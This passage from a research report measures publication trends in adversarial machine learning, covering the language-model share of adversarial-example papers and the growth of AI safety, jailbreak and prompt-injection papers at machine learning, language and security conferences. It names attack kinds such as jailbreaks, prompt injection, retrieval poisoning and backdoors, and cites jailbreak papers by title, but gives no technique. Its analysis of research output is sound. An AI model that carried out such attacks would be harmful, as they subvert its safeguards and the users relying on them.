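The boundaries between groups are somewhat arbitrary. For example, papers on agents that operate phones and computers are in the first group, although many of these agents work from screenshots. About a dozen titles could reasonably move to another group, which would change the shares by a few percentage points.

Jailbreaks account for a small part of the language model work. "Jailbreak" or "jailbreaks" appears in 12 of the 226 titles, and "prompt injection" appears in 11. Four of the 12 jailbreak titles are about multimodal models or image and video generators. Iyer and colleagues found jailbreaks in nearly four times as many papers as prompt injection, but they read the papers rather than just the titles, and many papers involve a jailbreak without naming it in the title. Other titles in the language model group concern poisoned documents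 in retrieval systems, hidden backdoors, and malicious add-ons for agents.

### How the classifier affects the share

The language model papers are concentrated near the bottom of the August list:

| Classifier score | Papers | Text-only language model papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 40 | 3 | 8% |
| 50% to 89% | 131 | 50 | 38% |
| 40% to 49% | 55 | 32 | 58% |

The first 40 entries alone would give the impression that little of the research concerns language models. None of the 12 papers with "jailbreak" in the title scores 90% or more, and three score below 45%. The language model share is 38% at the cut-off of 40% used here, but would have been 31% at a cut-off of 50%.

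The most likely reason is the training data. Carlini's list goes back to when adversarial example papers were mostly about images, so words common in image research, such as "perturbation" and "transferability", probably count strongly in a paper's favour. A paper about a malicious add-on for a coding agent may contain few of those words, even if it is about a model that fails under deliberate attack.

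If so, the list is probably missing a lot of language model papers that score just under 40%. It has 25 papers with scores in the 60s, 42 in the 50s and 55 in the 40s, so there may well be even more in the 30s. If there are 60, and 36 of them are about text-only language models (roughly the same share as in the 40s), including them would raise the overall language model share from 38% to 42%.

Other evidence suggests that the list misses many of these papers. The estimate from Kostikova and colleagues' data was about 225 papers on language model security in the first three months of 2025, or 75 a month. It excluded papers listed only under Cryptography and Security and those that barely discussed a limitation. Language model research had been growing quickly, so there were probably far more than 85 papers a month by August 2026.

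A low score may be correct, though, because some of these papers aren't about adversarial examples under Carlini's rule. For example, a benchmark for how safely an agent uses a phone may contain no altered input. Weighting each paper by its score, so that a paper at 40% counts as 0.4, lowers the language model share to about a third.

About a third is a reasonable estimate of language models' share of research on adversarial examples as Carlini defined it. If adversarial robustness includes any input designed to make a model fail, 38% is probably too low.

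### Fewer image papers, or just a smaller share

Image research can lose share without shrinking. If a field publishes 150 papers a month on images and 10 on language models, image papers make up 94% of the total. If the language model papers then rise to 90 while the image papers stay at 150, the image share falls to 63%.

The evidence points to a falling share. The 2021 computer vision survey drew on more than 400 papers published over three years at six leading computer vision and machine learning venues. Most of the papers from the machine learning venues still tested visual models.

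In August 2026, by contrast, 85 papers were about text-only language models, and only about half of the 74 in the "image and other" group were clearly about images or video. Even if every multimodal and unclear paper counted as image research, image papers would be less than half the list. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the survey's choice of venues favoured image research, but the Waseda classifier is probably biased towards it too.

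The shift towards language models seems to have begun around 2023. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) examined attack scenarios from 2013 to 2023 and found a surge in 2023 in attacks on transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, and especially on GPT models. Convolutional networks, long the standard for images, were also frequent targets over the period. The breakdown is incomplete because some scenarios didn't specify the model attacked.

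It is harder to tell whether the number of image papers has fallen. Research on tabular data, such as bank records, gives a partial comparison. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) counted papers on that topic, dating each by its first preprint where there was one. The number rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then began to level off. If the number of papers on a topic holds steady while language model research grows, the topic's share of the field falls.

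Adversarial machine learning as a whole was still growing in some of the largest countries. This is a wider subject than adversarial examples, and also includes attacks such as poisoning training data or copying a model. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *adversarial machine learning* page gives these figures for 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Change in annual output |
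|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8,984 | 27% | +105% |
| United States | 6,064 | 18% | −9% |
| India | 3,848 | 12% | +395% |
| United Kingdom | 1,405 | 4% | +23% |
| Australia | 1,013 | 3% | +89% |
| South Korea | 930 | 3% | +64% |
| Germany | 905 | 3% | −13% |

The American and German declines are small compared with the increases elsewhere. If each country's output had changed by the same amount every year, China would have published about 1,000 more articles in 2024 than in 2019, and the United States about 100 fewer. The shares imply a world total of around 33,000 articles, or roughly 460 a month, well over twice the monthly average for Carlini's list. But the figures don't separate image models from language models, so the growth could have come entirely from language models or from both.

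A rough comparison with Carlini's list suggests that August 2026 had fewer image and other papers than a typical month between 2019 and 2025. The "image and other" and unclear groups together had 114 papers in August 2026. Carlini's list grew by up to 182 papers a month on average, so a typical month would have had more than 114 papers of those kinds unless over a third of the list's entries were about language and multimodal models. A share that high is unlikely because the period includes three years before ChatGPT.

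This is fairly weak evidence that the number of image papers fell. August may be an unusual month, and Carlini may have included image papers that the Waseda classifier would reject. The test also can't show when any fall began or whether it has continued. Sorting a full month of titles from 2021 and another from 2024 by the same rule would give a much better answer. For now, the data support a smaller share for image research, while a drop in the number of image papers is plausible but unproven.

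## Safety and red-teaming papers at machine learning conferences

Each conference publishes a full list of the papers it accepted, which makes the share on a given topic easier to calculate than it is for arXiv. The lists leave out rejected papers, unsubmitted preprints and workshop papers, so they are a better measure of how far safety research has entered mainstream machine learning than of how much of it exists.

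### AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS

A dataset released in 2026 covers every paper accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025, a total of 55,794. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four classes. One was for AI safety, one for truthfulness, reliability and explainability, one for ethics and fairness, and one for general capabilities. The model then gave each safety paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to it on a seven-point rubric. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety:

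| Meeting year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.33% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.71% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.66% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 0.96% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.53% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.15% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.07% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.34% |

The share rose 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, but the 2019 figure is based on only nine papers. If the model had found six, the rise would be 38-fold, and if it had found twelve, it would be 19-fold. The growth measured since 2023 is more reliable.

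The 2026 row is incomplete because NeurIPS meets in December, but ICLR and ICML alone accepted almost as many papers in 2026 as all three conferences did in 2025. NeurIPS accepted 4,036 papers in 2024, according to *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025), a study of the size and influence of AI conferences. If NeurIPS accepts only that many in 2026, and 8.3% of them concern safety, the 2026 total for the three conferences will pass 1,300.

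The counts in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* can also be used to check the dataset's totals. The study counts 2,261 papers at ICLR in 2024. Subtracting these and the NeurIPS papers from the dataset's 8,905 leaves 2,608 for ICML. The same calculation gives 1,814 ICML papers in 2023 and 1,230 in 2022, a believable rate of growth. For 2021 it gives 1,473, more than for 2022, so the dataset may include a few hundred 2021 papers that the study omits. These would barely change the safety share for 2021 and would not affect later years.

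### How much of the rise is conference growth

The number of accepted safety papers rose 7.4-fold, from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025. This increase is the product of a 1.85-fold rise in all accepted papers, from 6,619 to 12,249, and a 3.98-fold rise in safety's share of them, from 1.53% to 6.07%.

The number of safety papers rose by 643 between 2023 and 2025. If only the size of the conferences had changed, there would have been 187 safety papers in 2025, 86 more than in 2023. If only the share of safety papers had changed, there would have been 402, or 301 more. The remaining 256 papers come from the two changes together, since the higher share applied to a larger programme. On a logarithmic scale, which divides the growth between the two factors with no remainder, the share accounts for 69% and conference size for 31%.

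The two years were quite different:

| Growth in | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 1.35 times | 1.38 times | 1.85 times |
| Safety's share | 2.72 times | 1.46 times | 3.98 times |
| Safety papers | 3.66 times | 2.01 times | 7.37 times |

In 2024, the number of safety papers grew mainly because they made up a larger share of conference papers. The number doubled in 2025, but the expansion of the conferences contributed almost as much as the rising share, so the field's priorities were changing less than the doubling alone would suggest.

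Submission deadlines probably explain part of the jump in 2024. ChatGPT came out after the ICLR 2023 deadline and only two months before ICML's, so NeurIPS was the only one of the three conferences that year for which researchers had much time to respond to the new interest. The 2023 conference counts are therefore close to a pre-ChatGPT baseline. This low baseline may also explain why the number of safety papers grew faster at conferences between 2023 and 2025 than on arXiv, where the count from the combined search rose 4.3-fold.

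Acceptance rates at the three conferences stayed between 20% and 30% throughout, so the conferences grew mainly because researchers submitted more papers. The dataset contains only accepted papers, so it can't show whether reviewers judged safety papers more or less leniently than others. If safety papers became easier to get accepted, their share of the programme would rise faster than their share of submissions.

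### Could classifier errors explain it?

The compilers revised the model's instructions until its decisions matched their criteria, and they published its reasoning for every paper. They describe the boundary between safety and related subjects, such as hallucination and fairness, as inherently fuzzy.

In 2019 the model picked out nine of 2,701 papers, so even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly included only 0.33% of that year's papers. At the same rate, it would have wrongly included up to 22 papers in 2023 and 41 in 2025. Removing those would leave 79 and 703 papers, an 8.9-fold rise, which is steeper than the published one.

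The error rate may not have stayed constant. A conference in 2025 had far more papers on language models than one in 2019, and many of these are close to safety but not about it. A paper on making a chatbot follow instructions more closely, for example, could be classified either way. But if the 2023 count is correct, safety's share stayed flat from 2023 to 2025 only if 557 of the 744 papers counted as safety in 2025 were misclassified. That 75% error rate is hard to believe for a model that reads abstracts, so the rise is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

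### Red-teaming, adversarial robustness and safeguards

Interpretability is the largest topic among these safety papers, with 657, followed by alignment training, with 457. The three topics related to attacks are adversarial robustness, with 298 papers, red-teaming, with 286, and safeguards, with 199. Together they account for 783 papers, which is a third of the safety papers and 1.4% of everything the conferences accepted. Each paper has only one topic, so none is counted twice.

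None of the three categories matches jailbreak research exactly. A paper on a new automated jailbreak could go under red-teaming or adversarial robustness, and a paper on a defence could go under robustness or safeguards. The total of 783 is therefore a better guide to the amount of work on jailbreak attacks and defences than any single category's figure, although some of the 783 will concern other threats.

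These totals cover all eight years together, but the dataset has only 114 safety papers of any kind from 2019 to 2022. At least 172 of the 286 red-teaming papers and at least 184 of the 298 adversarial robustness papers must therefore date from 2023 or later.

The three topics together account for 783 safety papers. Only 215 safety papers of any kind appeared before 2024, so at least 568 of the 783 date from 2024 to 2026. In those three years, the three topics made up between 27% and 37% of safety papers, and between 1.7% and 2.4% of all accepted papers. The upper figures are too high because they assume that none of the 783 is older, and adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, until interpretability overtook it in 2023. At least 63% of the safety papers from 2024 to 2026 were about something else, so the growth in safety papers at these conferences came mostly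 from other subjects, even if the number of papers on attacks also grew quickly.

The figure of 298 also looks far too low to cover all the robustness research at three conferences over eight years. The 2021 computer vision survey alone drew on more than 400 papers from three years, whereas the dataset has 66 safety papers on all topics from 2019 to 2021. Some of the survey's papers came from vision conferences that the dataset doesn't cover, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The compilers intended the safety class for frontier AI and misaligned systems, so a paper on altered photographs would probably go under reliability or general capabilities.

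If most of the image papers dropped out before the model assigned topics, the dataset can't show what share of robustness research concerns language models. The 298 remaining papers would be mostly about language models, largely because of how they were selected. A share calculated from them might be 80% or 90% even if the share across the field were much lower.

The titles and abstracts are public, so it would not be hard to measure what share of papers on inputs designed to make a model fail test language models. Someone could use a model to classify each of the 55,794 papers by whether it is about such inputs and what kind of model it tests. This would give the share for every year since 2019 under the same rule, which the arXiv lists of adversarial example papers can't provide.

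### Who writes the safety papers

The compilers also searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for the names of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. About 600 papers had a confirmed link to at least one of these. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a link, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the compilers could retrieve.

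The search missed an estimated 10% or so of affiliations, which would raise the 2026 figure only to 17% or 18%. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers with no visible tie to the organisations on the list, even though those organisations publish more each year. Ordinary machine learning groups now work on safety. They may also find the label useful, and a count of papers can't separate interest in the subject from use of the label.

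Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. If each paper is credited only to the organisation that led it, MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, comes first with 48, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's total is somewhat inflated because the compilers credited universities and institutes with leading a paper more readily than companies. Open Philanthropy is the philanthropic funder acknowledged most often, in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund in ten.

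### A keyword count at six conferences

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a rather different impression. It tracks "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness and explainability as well as security and safety. It uses keywords to find papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, at AAAI, which covers all of AI, and at the smaller AIES and FAccT, which specialise in ethics and fairness.

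| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI papers, six conferences | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 | 1.5 times |
| Of these, security and safety | 276 | 521 | 641 | 2.3 times |
| AI safety papers, three conferences | 101 | 370 | 744 | 7.4 times |

Responsible AI made up about 8% of accepted papers at the four general conferences in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. AAAI is an exception, as its share fell from around 13% in 2024. The share of papers on safety could still have risen, because security and safety papers grew from 28% of responsible AI papers in 2023 to 42% in 2025.

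The two datasets are harder to reconcile on how fast safety research itself grew. If Stanford HAI's six conferences together expanded as quickly as the other dataset's three, the share of security and safety papers rose by only about a quarter over two years in its data, while it quadrupled in the other dataset. The different starting counts explain much of this gap. Stanford HAI counted almost three times as many papers as the other dataset in 2023 but fewer in 2025, despite covering twice as many conferences.

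Stanford HAI counted 1,438 papers on security and safety over the three years, while the other dataset has at most 783 on red-teaming, robustness and safeguards in all eight years. The most likely reason for the difference is that words such as "security" and "robustness" also match older kinds of research, including attacks on image classifiers, which were well established before ChatGPT. Such keywords would also miss much of the work on interpretability and alignment training, which together make up almost half of the other dataset.

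Research on attacks alone probably grew between 2.3-fold and 7.4-fold from 2023 to 2025. The lower figure includes a lot of image research that was growing slowly or not at all, while the higher figure includes a lot of safety research unrelated to attacks.

Security and safety was the largest of Stanford HAI's four subjects and added the most papers in 2025. It grew 23% that year, less than the 33% for privacy and data governance, although Stanford HAI calls it the fastest-growing subject. Some papers count toward more than one subject, so the four totals for 2025 add up to 1,756, which is 235 more than the number of papers.

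The report's figures by country also need some care. From 2024 to 2025, the number of responsible AI papers fell from 788 to 394 for the United States and rose from 322 to 812 for China. Output can change quickly, but it would be odd for American output to halve in a year when the total rose by 19%. A change in how the compilers assigned papers to countries would produce the same pattern.

### The wider growth of language model papers

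The most extensive conference count of language model research covers far more than machine learning. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, collected 168,331 papers from 77 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024. They decided against keywords, because a relevant paper may use none of the expected ones and the vocabulary changes quickly. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, read each title and abstract instead and judged 16,193 papers, almost 10%, to be about language models:

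| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model papers | 503 | 1,105 | 1,595 | 2,027 | 3,854 | 7,109 |
| Change on previous year | – | +120% | +44% | +27% | +90% | +84% |

Growth was fastest in 2023 and 2024, although Xia and colleagues date the sharp increase from 2022, the year of slowest growth in their series. Their definition of a large language model includes BERT, a text-analysis model that Google released in 2018, so they already count hundreds of papers in 2019. This broad definition raises the early counts and so lowers the growth rate. From 2022 to 2024 their count rose 3.5-fold, compared with 4.8-fold for the arXiv papers that Kostikova and colleagues found by keyword. Xia and colleagues report no test of their classifier against human readers, so its error rate is unknown.

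By 2024, language models were the subject of over 60% of papers at the main language conferences, around 20% at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and about 10% in computer vision. Xia and colleagues identify themes at the three machine learning conferences that mostly concern making models cheaper and more efficient, for example through compression, and adapting them to new tasks.

Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose 7.7-fold from 2022 to 2024, more than twice as fast as language model papers across the 77 conferences. This comparison doesn't show that safety gained ground within language model research, because language models arrived at different times in different fields. The three conferences grew 1.78-fold over those two years. If the share of their papers about language models rose from 4.6% in 2022 to 20% in 2024, language model papers there grew as fast as safety papers.

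The true figure for 2022 could be above or below 4.6%. Kostikova and colleagues' checked data imply about 4% for arXiv that year across four categories, including the language-heavy Computation and Language. That suggests a lower figure for machine learning conferences, but Xia and colleagues' broader definition would raise it. On arXiv, the number of safety papers grew barely faster than the number of language model papers over the same period, and the conference figures are consistent with that.

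### Jailbreak papers at language conferences

Researchers who study language processing publish mainly at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, and since 2024 also at COLM, a conference devoted to language models. The first three have a second tier called Findings, for papers that reviewers consider sound but that don't make the main programme. Findings papers appear in the published proceedings and are far too numerous to ignore. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), a study of made-up references in papers from these conferences, counted both kinds:

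| | Main, 2024 | Findings, 2024 | Main, 2025 | Findings, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 941 | 975 | 1,699 | 1,387 |
| EMNLP | 1,268 | 1,003 | 1,809 | 1,405 |
| NAACL | 562 | 296 | 718 | 474 |
| Total | 2,771 | 2,274 | 4,226 | 3,266 |

The organisers' figures for 2025 are almost the same. ACL (2025) reported more than 8,300 submissions, of which it accepted 1,700 (about a fifth) as main papers and 1,392 (about a sixth) as Findings papers. ACL's main programme grew by 81% in one year. Across the three conferences, the total number of main and Findings papers rose by 49%, from 5,045 to 7,492. The number of jailbreak papers would have had to grow by more than 49% in 2025 for their share to rise.

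Jailbreak papers have appeared at all four conferences. *Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding* was published at ACL in 2024, and *AmpleGCG*, which trains a model to produce GCG-style attacks, was published at the first COLM the same year. In 2025 the main ACL programme included *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares 17 existing attacks on nine language models. Three of its authors had also worked on *Do Anything Now*, which appeared at a security conference, so a count limited to one field would miss part of the group's work on jailbreaks.

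Such papers can be counted by searching titles for "jailbreak", which would also match "jailbreaking". Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts yearly lists of accepted ACL papers with titles and abstracts. The search needs titles without formatting marks, which can split words. For example, the official citation record for Chu and colleagues' paper puts curly brackets around some capital letters, splitting the word "JailbreakRadar". A search of that record finds the paper only because "jailbreak" appears again later in the title.

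The bibliography of *SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt attacks and defences, suggests how many relevant papers a title search would miss. Of ten attack and defence papers it lists from machine learning and language conferences between 2024 and 2026, eight have some form of "jailbreak" in the title. The other two are *AutoDAN*, at COLM, and a NeurIPS paper on adversarial examples against safety-trained models. Ten papers are too few for a reliable rate, and papers with obvious titles may be easier to find when compiling a survey.

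A rough estimate is that ACL, EMNLP and NAACL published between 135 and 180 papers on language model security in 2025. This assumes that 60% to 80% of their 7,492 main and Findings papers were about language models, and that 3% of those were about security, the same share as on arXiv early that year. The estimate includes work on backdoors and privacy, so the number on jailbreaks would be lower, unless security is a more popular subject at these conferences than on arXiv.

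COLM is much smaller. Paper Copilot's *COLM 2025 Venue Overview* lists 418 accepted papers, and its table of authors' keywords shows why keyword counts are unreliable. The most common keyword is "Large Language Models", with 41 papers. "LLM" has 24, "LLMs" and "large language models" have 20 each, and "Large Language Model" has 19. Together these cover at most 124 papers, or 30%, although nearly every paper at the conference is about language models. Authors rarely state what their audience takes for granted, so as jailbreaks become a familiar topic, fewer papers about them may use the word in a title or keyword.

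## Language model papers at the leading security conferences

Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of papers on language model attacks at just the four leading security conferences: USENIX Security, ACM CCS, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) and NDSS. The closest is a keyword count that also covers seven other venues. Conference programmes and a smaller, hand-checked collection of papers help narrow the estimate for the years up to 2025.

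### A keyword count at 11 venues

*TopVenues* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a database of papers from security venues, built so that literature reviews could start from a fixed total. The May 2026 version has 9,925 records from 11 venues: 5,985 from the four leading conferences, 1,388 from four other conferences, and 2,552 from three survey publications. The database includes everything these venues publish, whether or not it concerns security. The number of records per year rose from 820 in 2019 to 1,991 in 2025.

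A keyword search for language model security found one paper from 2021, none from 2022, 10 from 2023, 73 from 2024 and 152 from 2025. Matches doubled in 2025, while total records grew by at most a quarter. Matches made up roughly 0.6% of records in 2023, 4% in 2024 and 7.6% in 2025, so very little of the increase comes from the conferences publishing more papers.

The search also found 52 papers dated 2026, all from survey journals because the database has no conference papers from that year yet. They make up 13% of the records dated 2026, a higher share than language model security papers had across all 11 venues in 2025.

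The paper doesn't give the exact search terms, and the matches may include papers that use language models as security tools. The search probably missed some papers at USENIX Security, the largest of the four conferences. When a team member checked 200 abstracts against the publishers' versions, only 34% of the USENIX Security abstracts were complete, compared with at least 87.5% at every other venue. The software had often saved only the first paragraph, so a search would miss any paper that mentions language models only later in its abstract.

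### Language models as targets and as tools

Some security papers study how to attack or protect language models, while others use the models for tasks such as finding software bugs. *Chasing Shadows* (December 2025) separates the two. Its team of 15 researchers searched the four leading security conferences and four software engineering conferences for papers published in 2023 and 2024, and found more than 1,000 candidates. They kept a paper if its main contribution depended on the language model and it either evaluated the security or safety of language models or applied them to a security task.

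Of the 72 papers that remained, 38 concern the models themselves, with 24 on their security and 14 on the safety of generative AI. The other 34 use models as tools:

- 15 detect vulnerabilities in software.
- 8 are on fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual inputs to make it fail.
- 6 repair vulnerabilities.
- 5 are on generating secure code.

Counts of papers at the four leading conferences leave out most of the research on language models as security tools. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reviews 100 papers on agents that do security work, published between 2023 and March 2026 at 73 venues. USENIX Security published four of them, and the other three conferences published at most one each.

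Conference labels don't always separate papers that use language models as tools from papers on attacks and defences. For its 2027 meeting, USENIX asks authors who apply machine learning to a security problem to choose that problem's field as the paper's primary field. A paper on using language models for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) therefore belongs under systems security, while a benchmark of prompt injection attacks belongs under the security of machine learning. Counting everything in the machine learning field would leave out many papers that use language models as tools, which helps when counting papers on attacks and defences but not when counting all language model papers.

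### Sessions named for jailbreaking

USENIX Security had a session called "LLM II: Jailbreaking" in 2024, according to DBLP's *33rd USENIX Security Symposium 2024* (2024). The programme also had "LLM I: Attack and Defense", "LLM III: Abuse" and "LLM for Security". LLM II is the earliest jailbreaking session identified at the four conferences. An earlier one in 2023 is unlikely, because the keyword search found only 10 papers that year across all 11 venues. However, NDSS and IEEE S&P met before USENIX Security in 2024 and could have had one first.

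USENIX Security had four sessions named for language models in both 2024 and 2025, but the number of papers in them roughly doubled. The 2024 programme had roughly 430 papers in nearly 100 sessions, so its four language model sessions probably had about 18 papers in total. DBLP's *34th USENIX Security Symposium 2025* (2025) lists nine papers in each of the four 2025 sessions, or 36 in total.

Even these sessions include papers on other subjects, so the table includes only papers whose titles are about attacking or protecting a language model. This covers models that also process images and systems built on language models, such as chatbots that look up documents.

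| Session at USENIX Security 2025 | Papers | About attacking or protecting language models |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Security and Attacks | 9 | 6 |
| LLM Privacy | 9 | 5 |
| LLM Security 2: Jailbreaking and Prompt Stealing | 9 | 9 |
| LLM Security 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 25 |

The 11 excluded papers include a benchmark of hate speech detectors and a study of whether AI agents can solve CAPTCHAs. A few titles could be either included or excluded, such as one on code-writing models that recommend nonexistent software packages.

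Only five of the 36 titles contain a form of the word "jailbreak", and all five are in the session named for jailbreaking. A sixth jailbreak title, about the image generator DALL·E, is in a session on images. The titles of at least nine papers in other sessions mention using language models as tools, for example to guess passwords or patch software.

### Estimates for the four conferences

The four conferences supplied about two-thirds of the *TopVenues* records from 2024 and 2025. If they also supplied two-thirds of the keyword matches, they published about 49 matching papers in 2024 and 101 in 2025. If only about half of those were about attacking or protecting language models, as in *Chasing Shadows*, the rough estimate is 26 such papers in 2024 and 53 in 2025.

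Another estimate for 2025 is about 75 papers, based on the 25 from USENIX Security. That conference publishes about a third of the four conferences' papers, and the estimate assumes that the other three had the same share of language model papers. For 2024, the upper figure of 49 is probably too high, because *Chasing Shadows* found only 38 papers on language model security and safety at eight conferences in two years.

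| Year | Keyword matches at 11 venues | Estimated attack and defence papers at the four conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Fewer than 10 |
| 2024 | 73 | 25 to 40 |
| 2025 | 152 | 50 to 100 |
| 2026 | No conference data | No estimate |

The number of language model papers at the security conferences clearly grew, though the exact counts are uncertain. The 2025 estimate would be 4% to 8% of papers at the four security conferences, compared with roughly 2% for red-teaming, robustness and safeguards at the three big machine learning conferences. The machine learning conferences probably still published more of this work because they are much bigger.

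The 2026 total is known for one conference, the NDSS Symposium, which lists 265 accepted papers, up from 211 in 2025. At least one of the 265 is about jailbreaking. If language model papers only kept their 2025 share of the programme, their number would rise by about a quarter.

### Conference papers on arXiv

Many papers at these conferences never appear on arXiv or are hard to find there. Barbieri and colleagues compared the 2,537 papers that the four conferences published in 2024 and 2025 with 27,749 arXiv preprints in the Cryptography and Security category. They found a matching preprint for 742 papers, or 29.2%. The rate ranged from 28.4% at USENIX Security to 31.1% at NDSS.

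A match required at least one shared author and a title similarity of 0.55 or more. Similarity was measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two titles share divided by the number of different words across both. For example, if short words such as "and" are counted, the preprint and final titles of Robey's position paper on robots share six of 12 different words. Their score of 0.5 would be too low for a match.

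This rule can miss papers whose titles changed, and the search left out preprints filed only under other categories, such as Machine Learning. That omission probably affects language model papers more than most security research, since their authors often come from machine learning. Chance matches between different papers could raise the rate, but about 94% of the matched pairs had the same title, apart from minor formatting differences.

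If the 29.2% share found on arXiv also applied to language model papers, an arXiv-only count would miss about 70% of those at the four conferences, or about 53 of the estimated 75 papers in 2025. Data from Kostikova and colleagues imply roughly 900 arXiv papers a year on language model security, so adding those 53 would raise the total by about 6%. An arXiv-only count would therefore give a reasonable idea of how much research there is, but a poor idea of what the security conferences publish.

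The median preprint appeared 154 days, or about five months, before the conference. A quarter appeared no more than 47 days before, and a tenth appeared at least 442 days before. NDSS meets in February and IEEE S&P in May, so a typical preprint for either dates from the previous calendar year. Most preprints for USENIX Security in August and ACM CCS in October appeared in the same year as the meeting. Yearly conference counts therefore trail arXiv counts by an amount that depends on the conference.

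A count limited to the four conferences misses most security preprints. Of the 5,185 posted in the Cryptography and Security category in 2023, 330 (6.4%) had appeared at one of the four by the end of 2025. Some of the others probably appeared at machine learning conferences or in journals.

Preprints were much more likely to be accepted at the four conferences if at least one author had already published at one of them. Of these 1,872 preprints, 15.9% were later accepted, compared with 1% of the other 3,313. Barbieri and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't show that a track record causes acceptance. Established groups may write better papers, or submit to these conferences more often. Because the four conferences' papers come mostly from people who have published there before, they can't be used to measure how many newcomers have taken up the subject.

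### Attacks, defences and review

Security conferences seem to favour attacks more than machine learning conferences do. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* classified 1,162 attack and defence papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy. At security venues, it found 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. At AI venues it found 332 and 297, or 1.1 to 1. The main conferences differ even more:

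| Conference | Attack papers for each defence paper |
|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| NDSS | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

The sample is limited because it covers all of AI security, not just language models. The choice of surveys also affects the ratios, since one survey, on attacks against models whose inner workings are hidden, cites 34 attack papers for every defence paper. Computer vision conferences also publish mostly attack papers, with 4.6 for every defence paper at CVPR and 17 at ECCV, so a conference's subject may matter as much as whether it is a security or machine learning conference.

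Judging by their titles, 18 of the 25 language model papers at USENIX Security in 2025 present attacks or weaknesses, four present defences, and three do both.

Security conferences may publish more attack papers than defence papers partly because reviewers hold defences to a higher standard. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* argues that an attack paper needs to break only one version of one model under favourable conditions, whereas reviewers expect a defence to withstand many attacks, including ones designed to get around it. But the paper offers no data on rejected papers, and the imbalance could also arise under even-handed reviewing if researchers submit more attacks.

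The security conferences' rules also affect which papers count as security research. For 2027, USENIX requires every machine learning security paper to have a threat model, which describes who the attacker is and what they can reach. The threat model must also address how general and practical the attack is. USENIX includes jailbreaks and prompt injection in its list of suitable attacks. A robustness paper must involve an attacker who deliberately interferes with the system. Work on random noise in the data is therefore out of scope, and USENIX will reject it without a full review. Such work fits more naturally at a machine learning conference, which is one reason that a search for "robustness" finds different kinds of papers at the two types of conference.

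For the 2025 meeting, USENIX also cut the number of submission rounds from three to two and began reviewing revised papers in the same round instead of the next one (USENIX, 2024). For 2026, it ended major revisions, leaving at most two weeks of supervised corrections, and limited each author to seven submissions per round. According to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026* notice, authors must now make their code and data available during review or explain why they can't.

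Security conferences can be as fast as machine learning conferences. The second submission deadline for USENIX Security 2026 was 5 February, about six months before the meeting, which is similar to the wait at ICML and NeurIPS. The wait from the first deadline was almost a year.

USENIX rejected the weakest papers in its second round after 40 days and decided on the rest after 98 days, on 14 May 2026 (USENIX, 2026). IEEE S&P took 116 days for its second round, from 13 November 2025 to 9 March 2026, according to AIScholar's *2026 47th IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy*.

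### Nine common pitfalls

Peer review at these conferences doesn't catch every problem. *Chasing Shadows* defines nine pitfalls in research with language models and looks for them in its 72 papers. Two reviewers read each paper separately and then discussed their differences. The table counts a paper as affected if the reviewers judged a pitfall clearly present, partly present or likely.

| Pitfall | Meaning | Papers affected | Papers that discuss it |
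|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training on internet data without checking whether someone has tampered with it | 20 | 0 |
| Label inaccuracy | Using a language model to label data or judge results without checking its answers | 15 | 9 |
| Data leakage | Training on data that may include the test questions or wouldn't be available in practice | 47 | 10 |
| Model collapse | Training on data that other language models produced | At least 10 | 0 |
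| Spurious correlations | Training a model that relies on irrelevant clues instead of learning the task | 22 | 2 |
| Context truncation | Using inputs that are too long for the model, so that part gets cut off | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity | Using one fixed prompt for every model, or a prompt too vague for the task | 23 | 5 |
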